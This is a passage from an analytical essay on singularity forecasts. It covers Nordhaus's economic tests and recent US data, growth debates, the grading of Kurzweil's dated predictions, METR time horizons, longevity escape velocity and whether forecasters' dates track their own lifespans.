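The table also uses three illustrative assumptions that are not Nordhaus's: capital is initially worth 2.5 years of output, people invest 20% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Growth of output per year | Output (year 0 = 1) |
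| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 4% | 1 |
| 20 | 42% | 6% | 2.6 |
| 40 | 58% | 11% | 13 |
| 60 | 77% | 23% | 240 |
| 70 | 86% | 38% | 3,200 |
| 80 | 94% | 74% | 210,000 |

In year 0, effective capital grows by about 13%, with 10 percentage points coming from better machines and 3 from having more of them. Since capital earns 30% of income, output grows by about 4%. By year 60, effective capital is growing by about 30% a year and earns 77% of income, so output grows by about 23%. Nordhaus's own simulation follows a similar path, and its growth rate exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

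Once capital earns nearly all the income, the growth rate itself rises by about 10% a year. This makes output roughly double exponential, like Kurzweil's curve for computing, but it is still not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

In this example, workers' share of income falls from 70% to 23% by year 60, but the average wage is about 80 times as high as at the start. Nordhaus warns that this result depends on treating all workers alike. If computers can fully replace one group, that group's wages fall along with the price of computing. His example is the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once. Their skill lost its market value after mechanical calculators arrived.

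If σ is 0.8 instead, output in this example can never exceed 4.2 times its starting level, however good the machines become, because labour limits it. Both 0.8 and 1.25 are well within the range of economists' estimates for real economies.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus tested the model against US data that mostly end in 2014 or 2015. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches about 80%. For the two tests that pointed towards a singularity, he extended the trend to that level.

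| Sign of an approaching singularity | What the data showed | Result | Implied date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital replaces labour easily (σ above 1) | Estimates on both sides of 1 | Ambiguous | None |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | None |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
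| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative | None |
| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Rising, mainly because of software, research and other intellectual property | Positive | More than a century away |
| Unmeasured gains from computers show up in other industries | No general acceleration from 1987 to 2014 | Negative | None |

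In the second test, productivity means total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after subtracting the contributions of extra labour and capital.

The first test is the most important but gives the least helpful result. In the published studies Nordhaus reviewed, estimates of σ range from 0.7 to about 1.25. His own estimate for US business from 1948 to 2014 was 1.08 if technical progress favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if he allowed for a steady bias towards one of them. In the model, 1.08 eventually leads to runaway growth and 0.66 leads to stagnation. For information capital alone, the estimates were mostly above 1 over the long run, but for computers they fell to 0.6 after 2000.

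Nordhaus's sixth test addresses an argument by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, that official statistics miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. Nordhaus reasoned that businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology. If statisticians had underestimated how much an airline's computers were improving, the airline would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured productivity would jump. He found no such pattern across industries, and only the makers of computers and electronics stood out, with productivity growth of about 8% a year.

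This check doesn't cover consumer purchases, and Nordhaus's draft appears to contain an arithmetic error about them. He supposes that statisticians understate progress in consumer technology, which is about 2.5% of GDP, by as much as 10% a year, and concludes that measured total productivity growth would be 0.025 percentage points too low. But 10% of 2.5% is 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of the growth he measured for 2000–14. Even an error of that size wouldn't hide an acceleration if it stayed constant.

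The dates in the table are also extrapolations and deserve the same suspicion as Kurzweil's. Nordhaus extends capital's share in a straight line, but in his model the share's growth speeds up before the share levels off. In the worked example, the share is 42% in year 20 and rising by 0.7 percentage points a year. A straight line from there reaches 80% after 54 years, while the model reaches 80% after about 43. His conclusion that the singularity "is not near" was a fair reading of the data, but 2100 is not a reliable date for it.

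### The indicators in 2025 and 2026

Even the 2021 journal version of Nordhaus's paper came out before ChatGPT, so his tests do not directly cover current AI systems. Two of his indicators now have figures up to late 2026.

US productivity has improved, though not beyond its historical range. Output per hour in businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), the fastest since 2020. Single quarters are unreliable, however. The first estimate for the same quarter, which appeared a month earlier in the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), was more than a percentage point lower. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.4%. Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3% a year, clearly faster than the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but almost the same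 as the average since 1947, which is 2.2%. (This is output per hour, which also rises when workers simply get more equipment, so it isn't directly comparable with Nordhaus's total factor productivity.)

Manufacturing figures fit Quiggin's picture of slow progress outside computing. Output per hour has grown by only 0.3% a year since 2019 and fell slightly over the past year.

Capital's share of income has moved further in the direction the singularity model predicts. Workers received 52.7% of business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, leaving 47.3% for everyone else. The straight line that takes Nordhaus's measure to 80% in 2100 would put it at about 45% now. The two-point gap means little, because statisticians have revised the data since he used them. At his rate of increase, the share would rise from 47.3% to 80% by about 2096, practically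 the same date as before.

Labour's share began to fall around 2000, long before AI could have caused it, and Nordhaus said that economists didn't understand the reasons. Greater market power for large firms would also lower the share. Over the past year, real hourly pay rose by 0.7% while output per hour rose by 2.4%, which arithmetically reduces labour's share.

Investment has changed the most. The Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated from the official accounts that spending on information-processing equipment and software, about 4% of US GDP, accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The 92% figure overstates the importance of this spending, because the United States imports much of the equipment, and imports are subtracted in calculating GDP. Building data centres also adds to GDP whether or not anyone uses them well, so an investment boom doesn't by itself show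 that AI is making the economy more productive.

The boom will take longer to affect Nordhaus's fifth indicator, information capital as a share of all capital. The country's private buildings, equipment and software are worth more than twice its yearly GDP, so spending 4% of GDP on new information capital adds less than 2% to the total each year. Computers also wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings.

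Productivity has recovered to its long-run average, labour's share has hit a record low, and investment is booming. None of this is close to the model's later stages. It could be consistent with the early stages, but it could also happen in an ordinary investment boom.

### What the tests leave out

The economist Robin Hanson, who had written his own model of growth with machine intelligence in 2001, discussed Nordhaus's paper in *Failed Singularity Model*. He considered the evidence against the model even stronger than Nordhaus did, because he took the best estimates of σ to be below 1. But he called it "far from the only possible" economic model of a singularity. He praised Nordhaus's work as a standard for others to meet, and asked whether anyone could find a simple model that fitted the data better.

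Hanson noted that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model although the rate of innovation never changes. Most believers in the singularity expect machines to speed up invention, as Good argued, so a model that fixes technical progress at 10% a year forever leaves out a large part of what they expect. Nordhaus tests whether capital is slowly taking over the economy, and all his tests could be negative until AI research began to accelerate itself. He knew about models with faster invention, but he set them aside because productivity growth hadn't accelerated and because they assume that research doesn't run into diminishing returns.

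The omission matters less for the tests of productivity, because output per hour would have to rise sharply before ordinary life changed as much as Kurzweil expects, whatever starts the explosion. If it has not risen sharply, that is evidence against the claim, now made by several technology executives, that such a change has already happened. It is much weaker evidence about whether one will start in 2030.

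Timing is the other difficulty. Economic statistics record what businesses have already done with a technology, and businesses took decades to reorganise around steam and electricity. In November 2026 Imas, an economist who had recently joined Google DeepMind, observed that the abilities of AI agents had grown exponentially while the broader economy had hardly changed. He and two colleagues argue that a single capable agent isn't enough, because the economy depends on organisations, and agents still have to learn to work together. They expect the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure.

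Nordhaus hoped that the indicators would "flash warning signals" in time for people to prepare. They would in his model, where the takeover takes decades. But the warning could be very short if Chan and colleagues are right that AI research would become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation. In that time the Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish figures for five or six quarters, with revisions as large as the one in 2026.

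However, lags can't explain flat statistics indefinitely. Someone who blames every disappointing productivity figure on lags could keep believing in an acceleration for decades after it ended, as von Foerster's followers did. The lag argument is testable only if its supporters say how long the lag should be.

### How much work the machines can take over

In September 2026, the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas addressed the AI industry's growth forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that AI could raise growth to something like 10% or 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an investor and former OpenAI researcher, had written of 30% or more, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas had advised people to expect years in the 2030s when the economy doubles.

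Moll and Imas call themselves "extremely bullish" on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already happening. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% or 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They recommend thinking about levels of wealth first. An economy that doubles in 15 years has grown by 4.7% a year, which would be remarkable for a rich country. Growth of 16.6% a year would make an economy ten times as large in 15 years and a hundred times as large in 30.

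They accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Normally, adding more machines to the same number of workers brings smaller and smaller gains. If machines can do the workers' jobs as well, that limit disappears, and a textbook model with ordinary-looking numbers produces explosive growth. Moll and Imas argue that five further conditions would all have to hold in practice:

1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
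2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone can afford to buy the output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

The second condition is essentially Quiggin's argument about demand. If automated goods become very cheap, people may spend their money on things that still require human workers or scarce materials, and those things will determine how fast the economy grows. Quiggin noticed the resemblance, and the essay prompted him to reissue his 2005 review as *The Singularity has been postponed* in October 2026.

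An explosion may not need all five conditions. In Nordhaus's example, growth passes 20% without any automation of research, though this takes almost sixty years. The fifth condition, automated research, therefore affects how soon growth explodes more than whether it can. It also has the most evidence in its favour, at least for research on AI itself.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Anton Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, models the US economy up to 2030 in three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

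In a separate model, Jones and Tonetti reach a much more modest result. They calculate that automation will leave output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. The gains are small because of what they call weak links. They assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, which means that a shortage of one kind of work can't easily be made up with more of another. People improve slowly, so the tasks they still do limit the output of the whole economy, however fast the machines become.

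In a simple case, every task is essential, machines do their share at no cost, and people move freely to whatever work is left. If machines take over half the work, people can do the other half twice as fast, and output doubles. If this happens over 15 years, with no other source of growth, the growth rates are as follows.

| Share of all work automated | Increase in output | Growth per year over 15 years |
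| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% |
| 76% | 4.2 times | 10% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% |
| 99% | 100 times | 36% |
| 100% | no limit | no limit |

On these assumptions, Moll and Imas's baseline corresponds to automating about half of all work by 2041, and double-digit growth requires about three-quarters. The speed of automation matters just as much. Automating half the work in four years would give growth of 19% a year, which helps explain how Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario reaches 15% without anything close to full automation. Such growth can be temporary, because it lasts only as long as machines keep taking over new work.

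Theories of a singularity and ordinary growth theory diverge at the final row. As long as people have to do even 1% of the work, output in this example has a ceiling. Nordhaus describes a race between the appearance of new tasks and the automation of old ones. In a model by Acemoglu and a fellow economist, Pascual Restrepo, people stay employed because they are better at the newest tasks. Nordhaus replies that a superintelligent machine could automate tasks faster than new ones appeared. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Philippe Aghion and two co-authors show that slow sectors can keep growth steady, with capital's share well below 100%, when nearly everything is automated, and can prevent an explosion in growth even when AI automates the production of ideas.

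Existing growth data can't show how much work will remain for people, because no economy has automated most of its cognitive work. Technologists and economists still disagree widely on the question, even when they have incentives to find common ground. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) suggests that they differ less in their beliefs about AI than in the assumptions they start from. Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed almost everything, to an economy made up mostly of other kinds of work.

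The market for AI may give an earlier hint than GDP. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, a new introduction to his old argument, Quiggin (2026) asks whether demand for AI will grow fast enough, as its price collapses, to bring in the revenue that data-centre builders expect. If superintelligent agents arrive, he writes, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. If AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics, society will still gain a great deal, but investors will lose most of the money they put into data centres. In late November he found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", though he added that nobody could be sure.

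Moll and Imas have backed their view by betting money that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Several years of 12% growth would refute their essay, but they would still win the bet.

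## How dated predictions have turned out

Moll and Imas can't win their bet before 2034, but the dates of many older predictions have already passed. Kurzweil has made more dated predictions than almost anyone. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099, and volunteers have graded its predictions for 2009 and 2019.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

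Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the grading. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013) covers the 2009 predictions, using 172 statements from the book. Volunteers rated each one as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, or said they couldn't decide. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did. Armstrong had recruited them on Less Wrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and on a futurology forum, so they were probably not hostile to Kurzweil's ideas.

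Armstrong set out the rules in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*. Each volunteer worked through the statements in a different random order, which stopped them from picking the easy ones. Kurzweil got two extra years, so a statement that had come true by 2011 counted. Volunteers were not to mark a statement down for being obvious, or to give vague wording the benefit of the doubt. They had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have expected, and whether that reader could have profited from believing the statement.

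A second group graded the same statements on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earned points for good works. Kurzweil had already graded his own predictions twice. In one count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he rated 89 of 108 predictions entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In the other, *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he rated 115 of 147 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

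| Who graded | Number of predictions | Correct or mostly correct | False or mostly false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Kurzweil, longer count | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Kurzweil, shorter count | 108 | 94% | not given |

Armstrong called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". Kurzweil complained that his critics quote his few misses and ignore his other predictions, and some did. Selective quotation can't explain Armstrong's results, because his volunteers graded the statements in random order.

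### Why vague predictions are hard to grade

Kurzweil predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009. He marked this as correct because people carried phones in their pockets and clipped music players to their sleeves, but someone reading the prediction in 1999 would more likely have imagined a computer sewn into a jacket. He has a better case for his prediction of displays that project images onto the eye, since a few existed, mainly for soldiers, and he hadn't said they would be common. He had, however, said that people would commonly use translation software on the phone. The Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving* describes him defending that prediction too, although by his own account the first commercial products appeared only in the second half of 2009.

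The score also depends on how the material is divided into predictions, since the same text can be counted as 108, 147 or 172 of them. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This is one miss and one hit if the two parts are scored separately, but a single miss if they are scored together. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be right put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10% to 20%, while Armstrong's more lenient reading gave over 50%.

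Nobody knows what score a reasonable person would have got. Many of the predictions depend on one another, since cheaper chips would make a dozen statements about computers come true together. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far better than chance, but nobody has worked out what score chance would produce for statements like these. A fair comparison would need a list of what other informed people expected in 1999. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, called Kurzweil's record "surprisingly good" without such a list, but that judgement depends on how difficult the predictions were, which the percentages don't measure.

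### His predictions for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, using volunteers recruited through a public call. The 34 volunteers made 3,078 assessments of 105 statements. They rated 12% of the statements true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 50% false, and couldn't decide about the remaining tenth.

The volunteers were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they judged false. Each was about virtual reality or three-dimensional communication, which Kurzweil had expected to be so convincing that people would often prefer it to meeting in person. The statement with the best score was that a human underclass would still be an issue. The second best was a more impressive prediction, that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

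Several of Kurzweil's misses look like correct predictions with the wrong date. He predicted that most meetings and teaching would be remote in 2019, which was false then but briefly true a year later because of the pandemic. The technology had been good enough for years, but Kurzweil had misjudged what people wanted to do with it, which his curves don't measure.

One volunteer suggested that Kurzweil might be right about the events but expect them in half the time they take. His predictions for 2019 would then come true in 2039, and the same book's prediction of human-level AI in 2029 would come true in 2059, which now looks much too late. A reader of Armstrong's first assessment had noticed that Kurzweil overestimated changes in hardware and biology but did much better on software. Speech recognition and live translation, for example, had improved enormously by the late 2010s.

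### Human-level AI by 2029

Vinge's thirty-year deadline, earlier than Kurzweil's, passed in 2023 without a machine of greater-than-human intelligence, but his wider range of 2005 to 2030 has not yet ended.

The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is METR's "time horizon". METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

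At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated growth before 2024 at only about threefold a year and expected a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which has not happened yet.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the human time for each task as exact, though sometimes only a few people attempted the task and sometimes none succeeded. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be as short as 12 or as long as 62.

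AI has advanced at least as fast in mathematics. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Fifteen months later, OpenAI posted its 722 papers on unsolved research problems.

In all these tasks, a computer can check the answer, or at least much of it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the recent acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can automatically reward a model for each correct solution, and warns that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the time-horizon chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work.

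METR has begun to test work that is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Time horizons leave out physical work, and they are based on a 50% success rate, which would be alarmingly low for an employee however long the task.

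In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who chat with it by text can't tell it from a person. Under the bet's rules, three judges each spend two hours with the machine and two hours with each of three people, and the machine has to fool at least two of the judges. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version with five-minute conversations. Judges who talked to a person and to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at the same time picked the machine as the human 73% of the time. It is much harder to fool a judge who has two hours and knows what to ask, so Kapor could still win, though few people would now think that likely.

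If METR's doubling time holds until the end of 2029, the horizon would be about 17 years of full-time work. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would be about six months. A machine with either horizon would be extraordinary, but only the first would be clearly beyond what any one person could do in a reasonable time, and which to expect depends on whether a trend less than three years old continues. Kurzweil's date, once an outlier, is now a respectable forecast, though it has not yet come true. If it does, Newsroom America's account of the judgement tasks suggests that the last arguments will be about those tasks.

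### What sceptics predicted

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded to Kurzweil's 2005 book with unusual sympathy. He shared Kurzweil's wish to end disease and death and thought the singularity broke no known law of physics. But he didn't think it was near, "where 'near' means before 2045, or even 2300". If forced to guess, he wrote, he would put human-level AI "a slog of many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises.

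His main reason came from his own field, where theorists are used to problems they can state perfectly but have no idea how to solve, so they learn to work on easier questions first and to avoid estimating how long the hard one will take. He also doubted that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible to people. Any computer above a fairly low threshold can run any other computer's programs, only faster or slower, so people might be able to follow such a mind by replaying its thoughts in extreme slow motion.

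Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing "ignorance of AI's key" with knowledge that the key was far away. He argued that powered flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years away or impossible when they were five years away. A commenter on *Aaronson on Singularity*, a discussion of the post on another blog, also objected that Aaronson's estimate of centuries had no justification at all. Both objections seem right, because not knowing how to build something is a reason to give a very wide range of dates, and Aaronson's range began too late.

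His expectations seem to have changed since then. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In September 2025 he announced a paper on quantum computing, his first in which a key step of the main proof came from an AI model, GPT-5. His doubts about nanobots and uploaded brains remain untested.

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of Kurzweil, wrongly predicted in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that only a program with general intelligence would beat every human at chess, and that such a program might get bored and prefer to talk about poetry. Kurzweil expected a computer to beat the world champion by 1998. IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997, and it could only play chess. In a 2023 interview, Hofstadter said that seeing his beliefs about AI collapse had been traumatic.

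In January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks made his scepticism easy to check by publishing dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel that run to 2050. He has graded them every New Year's Day since, starting with *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027 and to come from research that had already been published. He counts ChatGPT as a hit, which is fair, since the design behind it dates from 2017. He also predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out, but Waymo opened such a service to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has pointed out that remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck. That matters to the economics of the business, but from a passenger's point of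 view the prediction was wrong by about eight years.

Armstrong and colleagues judged the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus "very prescient" for his criticism of AI in the 1960s. Dreyfus argued that early successes with programs that follow explicit rules would not extend to everyday understanding, and for several decades they didn't. The systems that eventually made progress learn from examples instead, so his criticism was right about the methods of his time but a poor guide to what machines could ever do.

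Forecasters who expect fast progress have also been too cautious, or thought they were. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she considered this much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but it comes from a harder set of tasks, so it is unclear whether that prediction was right.

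On AI, the sceptics who gave dates or limits have mostly done worse than Kurzweil and Vinge, and Modis's ceilings on chips and internet use failed too. Believers in acceleration also set dates that have expired, from Adams's 1921 to von Foerster's 2026. It would also be unfair to judge the sceptics only by those who named a year, since many refused to and so made no dated prediction that could fail.

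### Longevity escape velocity

Kurzweil's promise that people will live as long as they want depends on longevity escape velocity, the point at which medicine adds at least one year of remaining life expectancy per calendar year. The biologist Aubrey de Grey popularised the idea in 2004. Passing that point wouldn't make anyone immortal. Someone whose yearly risk of dying stayed at 1% forever would live another 100 years on average, and about one in three would live longer. Kurzweil still expects people to die from accidents, violence and infections, as Gefen (2026) notes in *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’*.

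His dates for it have moved.

| Year of the prediction | When medicine would add a year per year |
| --- | --- |
| 2001 | By 2011 |
| 2018 | 2028–2030 |
| 2024 | 2029–2035 |
| 2026 | About 2032 |

In his 2001 essay on accelerating returns, Ray Kurzweil predicted that within ten years life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year, which did not happen. The encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity* records a revised date of 2029–2035. Xataka On's *Humans Are Living Longer and Longer* reports that he gave 2029 in a conversation with the investment firm Bessemer Venture Partners. The recent dates are fairly consistent, but it is too early to tell whether they are wrong.

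24 Канал's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on Kurzweil's forecast, quotes US Social Security Administration figures showing that a man of 60 can expect to live 21.79 more years and a man of 61 can expect 21.04. His remaining life expectancy therefore falls by about nine months during that year. Escape velocity would require medical progress to make up that loss every year for as long as he lives.

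At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10% with each year of age. If medicine cuts the risk at every age by 2% a year, then after five years a person of 70 faces the risk that a person of 69 used to face, a gain of one year in five. To gain a full year every year, medicine would have to keep cutting death rates by about 10% a year.

### What the mortality data show

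In a 2024 paper in *Nature Aging*, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and eight countries with some of the longest-lived populations, among them Japan, Switzerland and Spain. Outside the United States, life expectancy at birth rose by an average of 6.5 years, or about 2.7 months per year. That is less than a quarter of escape velocity, at which life expectancy rises by a year every year. In most places the gains were getting smaller.

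Kurzweil's own figures for the pace are higher. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and he now puts the rise at about four months a year. So even by his account, the pace has fallen over a quarter of a century in which computing became thousands of times cheaper.

Olshansky's explanation is largely arithmetic. Much of the twentieth-century increase came from saving children and young adults, each of whom gained many decades. Now that most people in rich countries reach old age, preventing a death usually adds a few years, because someone saved from a heart attack at 85 soon faces cancer or dementia. The paper estimates that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100 unless scientists find a way to slow ageing itself. (A 2009 report in the *Lancet* had predicted that more than half of babies would get there. Kurzweil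 told The Washington Times (2009) that an estimate of 100 was "absurd", by which he meant too low.)

In a 2025 study that supports the same conclusion, José Andrade and two other demographers forecast the lifespans of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries. They found that life expectancy was rising from one birth year to the next only about half to two-thirds as fast as it had in the early twentieth century, and predicted that none of these generations would live to 100 on average.

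Sceptics of longer life also have a mixed record. The demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in 2002 that experts had repeatedly announced a maximum life expectancy, which some country had usually passed within a few years. The highest national figure for women had risen by almost three months a year since 1840. Olshansky has done better than most. In 1990 he and two colleagues wrote that average life expectancy was very unlikely to exceed 85 without a breakthrough against ageing. More than thirty years later, Japan is just below that figure and Hong Kong just above it.

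Believers in life extension reply that the mortality records can't show what a treatment that slows ageing would do, because they come from a world without one. This is a good reply to anyone who uses the data to prove that radical life extension is impossible, but Olshansky makes an explicit exception for slowing ageing and considers it a worthwhile goal. In Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century*, an advocate responding to his paper concedes in the title that progress is too slow, but insists that betting against success before 2100 would be foolish.

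But if we can't use past mortality to predict what a future treatment will do, we can't use it to predict when that treatment will arrive either, so the 2032 prediction needs other evidence. Kurzweil points to AI, which he expects to test millions of possible drugs in simulation. Gefen reports that researchers are already using AI to look for treatment targets, and that some are trying to restore damaged cells by partly resetting them to a younger state. Most of this work is still in cells, animals or small early trials, and much of it aims at particular diseases of old age.

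Olshansky told *Popular Mechanics* in November 2026 that escape velocity is "voodoo demography". He argues that a drug said to add twenty years of life needs proof that people who took it lived twenty years longer than similar people who didn't, rather than dying of something else. That could take decades. But escape velocity for a whole population would show up much sooner, because death rates falling by 10% a year would be unmistakable in national statistics within two or three years. If Kurzweil is right about 2032 and the treatments are widely available, the fall should be obvious by about 2035.

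His forecasts about AI and about ageing should therefore be judged separately. Human-level AI by 2029 seemed far-fetched when he proposed it, but it seems reasonable now, after several years of measured progress. The forecast about ageing has missed its first date, and the quantity it predicts has been growing more slowly. AI could still make that forecast come true by finding treatments that people would have taken a century to find. But the treatments would still have to be shown to work in people, and faster computers would not make their effects on ageing appear any sooner.

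## Who makes the forecasts and whether the dates follow their lifespans

Kurzweil was born in 1948, so he will turn 84 in 2032, when he now expects medicine to start to outpace ageing. Critics have long suspected that dates like this come from the forecaster's age and have little to do with the evidence. Most claims about motives are hard to check, but anyone can test this one by comparing forecasters' birth years with the dates they predict.

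### From a conference talk to a "law"

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab noticed that some of her colleagues, all men, expected to escape death by uploading their minds. She gave a talk about this in 1993, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks, another colleague, later described. For everyone she could find who had publicly predicted mind uploading, she compared the predicted date with the year that person would turn seventy. By Brooks's account, the two matched in every case.

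Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on his blog The Technium. He reported that Maes had neither written up the talk nor kept the data. Brooks gave no sample size, but it must have been small, because few people had published a date for uploading by 1993. The catalogue of Ars Electronica, the Austrian festival where Maes spoke, lists a different contribution from her that year, "Building Artificial Creatures". The result therefore rests on Brooks's summary, though the mismatch doesn't show that he misremembered, since Maes could easily have printed one text and delivered another.

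Joel Garreau noticed something similar while writing his book *Radical Evolution*. He suggested that once people think a technology is achievable, they tend to expect it within their own lifetimes. Kelly combined the two hunches to define the Maes-Garreau point, the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is alive. He proposed as a law that most of the favourable predictions about technology fall before that point.

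The law is weaker than the story, in which the dates cluster just before the forecaster's death. A date satisfies the law if it falls at any time before that death, which gives a 30-year-old about fifty years to choose from. Kelly then collected all the dates for the singularity he could find and reported that half fell within the forecaster's life, assuming that everyone lives to 100. The law requires "most" dates to do so, and few people live to 100, so his chart hardly supports even the law. He also offered an innocent explanation, that people struggle to imagine the world after their own deaths and so describe a future they can picture.

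### Testing the dates against lifespans

Stuart Armstrong, who organised the grading of Kurzweil's predictions, ran a larger test with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute, a research group that took the singularity seriously. Their paper, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), used 257 predictions about AI that two of the institute's researchers had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint of any range.

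The forecaster's lifespan could be estimated for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22%, gave a date within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. An earlier version of the test, in Armstrong's 2012 post *AI timeline predictions*, found 6 out of 37, or 16%.

For that earlier version, Sotala kept one prediction per person and assumed that everyone would live to 80, or to their present age if they were already older. Fourteen of his 37 dates fell within about ten years of the forecaster's expected death, which shows some bunching, but seven came before that year and seven came in it or later. People who hope that AI will save them need it to arrive before they die, so wishful forecasting should produce a surplus of dates just before 80 and a shortage just after. Neither appears, though fourteen dates are too few to rule out a modest effect. Kelly's weaker law did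 no better, since only 31 of the 65 predictions that Sotala could classify fell within the forecaster's expected lifetime.

AI Impacts looked at the same question after removing duplicates, survey results and repeated forecasts by the same person, which left 65 of the original 95 predictions. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the correlation between a forecaster's age and the predicted number of years until AI is −0.017, which is practically zero.

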